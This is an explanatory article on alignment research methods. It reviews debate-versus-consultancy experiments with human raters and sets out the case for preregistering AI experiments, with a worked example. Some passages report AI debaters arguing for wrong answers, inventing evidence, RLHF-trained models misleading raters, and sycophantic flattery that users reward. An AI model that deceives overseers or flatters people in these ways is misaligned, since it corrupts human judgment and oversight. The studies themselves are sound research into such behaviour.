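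Raters were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. But the evidence for the difference in accuracy is weak. The percentages and p-value correspond to 130 correct debates and 71 correct consultancies, and if raters had been wrong in one more debate, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in accuracy runs from roughly 0 to 20 percentage points. When the team allowed for differences in skill between raters, the p-value was 0.0487.

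The team also began collecting debates in February 2023 but consultancies only in June, with a partly different group of people. By then the raters had spent months judging debates, with feedback after each one, but were new to consultancy. This could have widened the gap between the two conditions.

Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not make raters more accurate. Raters were correct in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, in which they questioned a single GPT-4 consultant. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, raters were correct more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), so there was little successful deception for an opponent to expose.

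#### A benefit with AI debaters

Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and improved its arguments by generating 16 at each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 raters through the platform Pareto and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These raters practiced for five weeks and then made 953 judgments in the test.

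Raters were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Debate and consultancy each had a static version, in which raters read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which they could take part. Debate beat consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions, and taking part in the debate didn't improve accuracy. Each rater supplied about 45 judgments. If the test treated these as independent, it may have understated the p-values, and the interactive result was only just below 0.05.

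The 10-point benefit that Khan and colleagues found is barely compatible with the earlier result for GPT-4, whose 95% confidence interval runs from debate being about 15 points worse than consultancy to about 10 points better. Better debaters, better-trained raters or chance could each account for the difference.

The software that checked quotations was probably important too. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the rater would have no way to know. Raters in the RLHF experiment similarly often believed invented evidence, even though they had the real text on screen.

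### How the comparison affects the verdict

The 10-point gaps that Michael et al. and Khan et al. found depend on their choice of comparison. If an AI consultant argues for whichever answer it believes and is right 90% of the time, a rater who always agrees with it will also be right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the raters who watched debates. If the researchers instead assign the consultant's answer at random, that rater will be right only 50% of the time. Random assignment is a reasonable way to study experts who may be lying, but it provides little evidence about whether debate improves on asking a good model.

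*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments with human raters. Both tested whether structured assistance improves on open consultancy, in which the model is free to give its own answer, though neither was clearly a debate. The assistance brought no overall advantage. The researchers also knew of no public test in which any method of this kind had beaten open consultancy with human raters and a current leading model.

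It is also unclear whether raters gain from the exchange or just from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with an AI judge rather than people. The judge was right about 77% of the time after a debate, nearly as often after reading two opposing arguments written independently, and 68% of the time with a single consultant. Rebuttals therefore added little, as in the 2022 experiment with human raters. If people respond the same way, a developer could get most of the benefit of debate by asking for the best case for each answer.

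Raters in the QuALITY experiments had no strong opinions about a story they had never read, so those experiments don't show whether debate can change a mistaken judgment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can for people, but not for weaker AI models. This is encouraging for debate, but people might also correct their judgments by questioning a single good model, so the finding alone doesn't answer the objection about open consultancy.

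### Direct and conceptual replication

Psychologists distinguish direct replication, which repeats the original procedure with new people, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different procedure. The debate experiments are conceptual replications. In 2023, raters no longer had access to the story, debaters could answer questions, the rater pool was different, and debate was compared with a single expert instead of the excerpts. Any of these changes could explain why debate helped in 2023 but not in 2022. The 2023 result doesn't show that the 2022 result was wrong, and both may be accurate for their own conditions.

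A successful conceptual replication is evidence that a finding doesn't depend on one particular setup. The 10-point benefit over a randomly assigned consultant appeared with human debaters and again with AI debaters, in different rater pools and under different rules. Together, the two experiments support this narrow claim better than either does alone. But the two teams were not fully independent, since Samuel Bowman is an author of all three QuALITY papers. Every team also selected its raters for skill, so it is still unknown how well debate works for ordinary crowd workers.

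When a conceptual replication fails, supporters of the original claim can always blame something that changed. Debate's supporters could attribute the 2022 result to short exchanges and the GPT-4 result to weak debaters. Both explanations are plausible, and Michael and colleagues offered the second themselves, but the original experiments can't test either. A direct replication would allow fewer such explanations.

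The static debates from Khan and colleagues would be the easiest to repeat, because a new team would only have to show the same transcripts to new raters. About 260 debates and 260 consultancies, each with a different rater, would give 80% power to detect a gap between 84% and 74%. If each rater judged many transcripts, the study would need more debates and consultancies.

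## Preregistering alignment experiments

A team that repeats a debate experiment by showing the original transcripts to new raters can still decide, after seeing the answers, which raters to exclude and what counts as a successful replication. Preregistering the plan would let readers see such decisions.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI researchers should preregister their experiments. This position paper from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, covers experiments in which language models replace human participants, for example by playing economic games or judging moral dilemmas. Much of the argument also applies to studies with human raters, since these too start with researchers choosing a model, a prompt and settings.

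### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want. Some are familiar from psychology, such as removing outliers. Others are specific to AI, such as the model version, the randomness of its answers, how much text it may write before answering, and whether to ask again after a refusal.

A researcher experimenting on AI agents can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon, at little cost, and publish the results of one. Psychologists also have many choices in how they run an experiment, but they have to pay participants each time they try another version. Benchmarks cost little to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. In their early stages, human feedback studies have the same weakness as agent experiments. A team can try many prompts and model versions with an AI judge, then pay human raters to assess only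 the combination that looked best.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. The test combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

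$$9 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 2{,}430$$

Each combination gave an anchoring index, where 0 means no effect and a positive value means estimates moved toward the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models scored from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, each from a defensible experiment. Even finding the effect in three models would be weak evidence if the researcher chose them after seeing the results, because there are 84 ways to choose three models from nine.

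The range overstates how much the analysis alone can change, because only the outlier rule concerns analysis and the other five factors change the experiment itself. Some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others, so two opposite results could both be correct. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration of how much room researchers have to search for a convenient combination, and it can't show how often they do.

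### The template, and what human raters add

Vaccaro's preregistration template covers the choices in the left column below. The right column lists what a team would need to add if people rate the responses.

| In Vaccaro's template | Additions for human raters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and date of access | How the team picks the responses that raters see |
| Every prompt, word for word | The raters' instructions, word for word, and the form they fill in |
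| Pilot history, including the prompts and models tried | Pilot ratings, and any earlier results from AI judges |
| Rules for excluding refused or malformed responses | Rules for excluding and replacing raters |
| Primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule | The tie rule, how to combine ratings, and how the test allows for repeated judgments by one person |
| – | Who the raters are, how the team recruits and pays them, and how many comparisons each one makes |

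The pilot history is the most useful of these fields for AI research. It is acceptable for a team to try 15 prompts before registering one, but readers should know that it did, since the team may have kept that prompt because it produced the expected result. Readers have to trust the team to report its pilots honestly, just as they have to trust its statement that it has not started collecting data.

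Researchers can still adapt their methods if they set the rules beforehand. In one of Vaccaro's examples, a team commits to using harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. A team that wants to show that a result holds across several models has to name them all in advance and report every result.

### Earlier proposals

Preregistration was rare in language research when van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the field's main archive. They found four papers that mentioned it, only two of which shared their own preregistration. They drafted question lists for several kinds of study, including 20 questions for human evaluations, mostly taken from the datasheet that ReproHum later used. Those 20 questions cover the raters' background and training, what they see and the study's statistical power, but not the hypothesis or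 when to stop collecting data, so a team would also need a general form that covers both, such as the one on the preregistration website AsPredicted. The list for repeat studies includes the question of what would count as success, which many replications would benefit from answering in advance.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues also pointed out that a team can preregister the human evaluation alone. This option suits RLHF, where developers may adjust a model for months before anyone rates the final version.

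In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) divide preregistration into two stages. Researchers define the problem and the measure of success before training a model, then record the finished model's details before testing it. The team tried this with six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to build a model that predicted depression in teenagers. Five saw clear value in the procedure. But even after using the form, three said they would respond to a disappointing test score by changing the model and reusing the test data, which would make the final score too optimistic.

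The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposed a registry linked to a journal that would publish results whatever the outcome, so that researchers would stop repeating one another's unpublished failures. The author was doubtful, however, because reviewing plans would take experts' time and a failed experiment reveals little if the researchers ran it badly. The author favoured cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

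### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to know whether people prefer chat models trained with a new method, A, to models trained with an established one, B. Its preregistration could look like this:

| Field | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Raters prefer responses from models trained with A. The smallest win rate that would matter is 55%. |
| Training seeds | Train the same starting model ten times with each method, using seeds 1 to 10. Use the final version from every run, and compare the A and B models that share a seed. |
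| Prompts | Draw 2,300 at random from a named public collection of user requests, 230 for each pair of models. Use each prompt once. |
| Rater pool | Adults in the UK who are fluent in English, recruited through Prolific. Nobody from the pilot takes part. |
| Task | Each rater makes ten comparisons, with the responses unlabelled and in random order. |
| Sample size | 230 raters, with 23 for each pair of models. |
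| Tie rule | Raters may answer "no preference", which counts as half a win for each model. |
| Exclusions | Replace any rater who fails either of two attention checks. Keep refusals and empty responses. |
| Analysis | Calculate A's win rate for each of the ten pairs, then compare the ten results with 50% in a two-sided t-test at the 5% level. |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 230 accepted raters or after 30 days. Nobody calculates a win rate before then. |
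| Pilot history | Twenty people tested two versions of the instructions. An AI judge compared the methods once, on other prompts, and preferred A. |

The sample size depends on how much the results vary between training runs. Suppose A's true win rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across the ten pairs. With ten comparisons per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, and the limited number of ratings adds its own variation:

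$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 1.45}{230}} \approx 0.04$$

That is 4 points, which combines with the 3 points from training to give a total standard deviation of 5 points ($\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}$). A t-test on ten such results has about 80% power to detect a true win rate of 55%. If the team trained only three pairs and spread the same 2,300 ratings across them, power would fall to about 27%, because three results are too few to reliably estimate how much training runs vary.

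The plan should also state how the team will interpret each possible result. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.6 points either side of the average. An average of 54% would support the hypothesis. An average of 51% would give an interval of 47.4% to 54.6%, so the team could conclude that any advantage is too small to reach the 55% it cares about. An average of 52% would be inconclusive because the interval would include both 50% and 55%.

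How a team counts ties can change the headline win rate. If raters choose A in 40% of comparisons, B in 30% and neither in 30%, A's win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win for both sides, but 57% when ties are dropped. The team can report both figures, but it tests the hypothesis using the rule it preregistered.

A team comparing two finished commercial models can't retrain them with different seeds, so it would leave seeds out of the design. About 1,140 comparisons from 114 raters would be enough to detect a 55% win rate, but the result would apply only to those two models, not to the methods used to train them.

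### Preregistered experiments with people

Several teams have preregistered experiments on how people respond to AI. *HumanAgencyBench* preregistered one part of a larger project, the human check of its AI judge, as van Miltenburg and colleagues had suggested.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent came to agree more with it were 81% higher than in debates between people. The 95% confidence interval ran from 26% to 161%, so the size of the effect was still very uncertain even with 900 participants.

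*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering responses higher in quality. The researchers varied the flattery themselves, so this is more direct evidence about what raters reward than a correlation in old preference data.

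These studies show that academic teams can preregister experiments on persuasion and sycophancy with samples far larger than the 35 readers and ten programmers in the test of whether RLHF misleads people. None retrained models with several seeds, which would be the expensive part of the worked example. The 2,300 ratings would cost less, at $1,150 if each cost 50 cents, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' budget example, though comparing long answers would probably cost more.

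### Does preregistration work?

One argument for preregistration is that flexible analysis easily produces false positives. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a 2011 simulation by Joseph Simmons and colleagues in which combining four common kinds of flexibility raised the false positive rate from 5% to over 60%. A plan that fixes those four choices in advance would bring the rate back to 5%.

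Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Scheel and colleagues (2021) examined registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of registered reports, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

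Those gaps are large, but researchers chose which studies to preregister. They may have used registered reports for ideas they already doubted, which would lower the success rate even if preregistration had no effect. Vaccaro also cites van den Akker and colleagues (2024) in support, but that study compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects. The preregistered studies did have larger samples.

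#### Vague plans and unreported changes

One reason for the mixed results is that many plans constrain researchers very little. Maziarz describes a review of 300 psychology papers, which found that preregistrations often lacked details of the method and that researchers often departed from their plans without saying so. In another study, about half of preregistered psychology papers left out at least one registered hypothesis. Researchers who observed a Dutch clinical trial found that the team could not have registered some of its decisions because it made them without noticing that there were alternatives.

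Brodeur and colleagues studied 15,992 statistical tests from economics experiments and concluded that an analysis plan can reduce selective analysis if it is detailed enough. In a human feedback study, a plan that says "we will exclude inattentive raters" would therefore offer little protection unless it also named the attention check and set a fixed pass mark.

#### A retracted paper about rigour

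*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2024), by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, studied 16 new findings from teams that used large samples, preregistration and open methods, and reported strong support for these practices. According to the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog, 86% of the replications were significant and the effects averaged 97% of their original size.

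*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Critics had found that the project was registered to test a "decline effect", in which merely studying a phenomenon makes it weaker. *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (Bak-Coleman and Devezer, 2024) explains that the project found no such effect and that its authors moved most of those results to a supplement. The published article instead focused on replicability, using measures and analyses that the authors had not preregistered, although they said they had. The authors included Brian Nosek, a leader of the 2015 replication project in psychology.

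In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024), one of Hofman's co-authors, describes reviewing the case for the journal. Hullman found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilot studies and concluded that such practices do not "transform your results into solid science".

The retraction removes some evidence for preregistration but doesn't show that the practice fails. Because the original plan was on file, critics could prove that the aim had changed. But the paper had already passed peer review, and the investigation took more than seven months. A registered plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the finished paper, which reviewers could do before publication.

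#### Gaming the design instead

Maziarz argues that the replication crisis would continue even if researchers preregistered perfect plans and followed them exactly. Journals reward novelty, and results often depend on small details of design, so researchers can register whichever design seems likely to produce a new result. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". The literature would still fill with contradictory results, even if each study were conducted honestly.

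Preregistration does not stop a company from choosing prompts that favour its own chat model. A company whose model writes good code could preregister a comparison in which half the prompts are about programming, follow the plan exactly, and win. Drawing prompts at random from a public collection limits this, though the company could still pick a favourable collection. It would be better for the developers of both models to agree on the prompts before either sees any ratings.

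Maziarz cites evidence that the incentives and fragile results both exist, but doesn't measure how often researchers choose designs this way. Some of the resulting contradictions would also be informative. If one preregistered study finds that raters prefer A for code and another finds that they prefer B for poetry, both can be right, and the studies' plans would help readers see why the results differ.

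### Objections from AI research

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux present the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023). They conclude that language researchers should have to preregister only when they are testing a hypothesis and a false positive could do serious harm, as with medical or legal systems. In other cases, they think mistakes do little harm and other researchers correct them quickly. This is less true of human feedback studies, because repeating one requires new raters, and developers may use a mistaken finding to train widely used models before anyone repeats the study.

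They also argue that negative results are harder to establish. One success shows that a method can help, but showing that it never helps would require testing every possible setting. The worked example avoids this problem because its question is narrower. An interval wholly below 55% shows that method A lacks an advantage of that size for those models, prompts and raters, though the result may not hold in other settings.

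#### Models change within months

A developer may replace a model before a slow study is finished. OpenAI had released several newer models by the time Salvi and colleagues' paper on GPT-4 appeared in a journal. Preregistration adds little delay, since filling in a form takes much less time than recruiting hundreds of people. Registered reports add more, because reviewers have to approve the plan before data collection starts.

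If researchers generate and save all the responses before they recruit raters, the study can continue even when a company withdraws the model. Van Miltenburg and colleagues regard system outputs and human judgments as separate kinds of data, so a team can still preregister the ratings after saving the outputs, provided it discloses that the outputs already exist. Saved responses don't make the result more relevant to the next model, however, which is a reason to test claims about training methods or response styles instead of claims about particular products.

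#### Exploration comes first

Many discoveries about language models come from noticing something unexpected. Søgaard and colleagues worry that if preregistration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors will steer students toward safe, predictable hypotheses. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore freely if they label the work as exploratory, then test any surprising results in a preregistered follow-up.

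Registering a prediction and then testing it on new data works well when new data are easy to get. A team that notices raters favouring confident answers can register that pattern as a prediction and recruit new raters the following week. This works less well for large training runs, which a team may be able to afford only once. In that case, the team can at least register the human evaluation before anyone rates the model's outputs.

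John Horton and colleagues objected in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low costs make it easier to search for a good result, and that publishing the final code doesn't reveal the versions that failed. Human ratings cost more, but the final code also doesn't reveal which versions failed in the cheap tests that came before them.

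#### Companies keep plans secret

Companies may not want to reveal what they are testing. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that researchers can keep a time-stamped preregistration private until they finish. This prevents rivals from copying the idea, but it doesn't prevent selective publication. A company could file ten private plans and reveal only the one that succeeded, much as companies could test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish one score. A registry could reduce this problem by immediately publishing the number of plans each company files and releasing the details later.

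According to the forum post on a safety database, some results could be dangerous to publish, so a registry should not require researchers to release them. Even from an unexplained gap in the registry, others might guess what the researchers found. This concern is serious for research on weapons or hacking, but rarely for studies of which chatbot people prefer.

### Registered reports and the Alignment Journal

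Registered reports address selective publication most directly, because the journal commits to publishing a study before its results exist. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no language research journal that offered them. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, has not announced them either. It plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to publish a reviewer's summary beside each article (*An alignment journal features and policies*, 2026).

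The journal's scope would also exclude many human feedback studies. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* (2026), the journal welcomes negative results and refutations of published work, but its editors are unlikely to review papers on human-AI interaction for now. They will also reject benchmark papers and model evaluations that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, so a plain comparison of two chat models would probably not qualify.

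Jess Riedel, one of the journal's two managing editors, has argued against making preregistration compulsory. In a forum discussion, Riedel called it cumbersome for exploratory science and pointed out that authors could publish in another journal that didn't require it. Riedel thought it better suited to late-stage medical trials and to major disputes that need a decisive experiment. The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people is arguably one of these, since the critics' repaired models still need testing with human raters.

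Alignment researchers can submit registered reports without waiting for a specialist journal, because the peer review service PCI RR reviews plans and finished studies itself. Participating journals commit to accepting the papers it recommends without further scientific review, as long as the papers meet requirements such as subject area and minimum statistical power. Reviewing plans in advance is also feasible on a large scale. The SCORE programme did it for its replications of 274 claims from the social and behavioural sciences.
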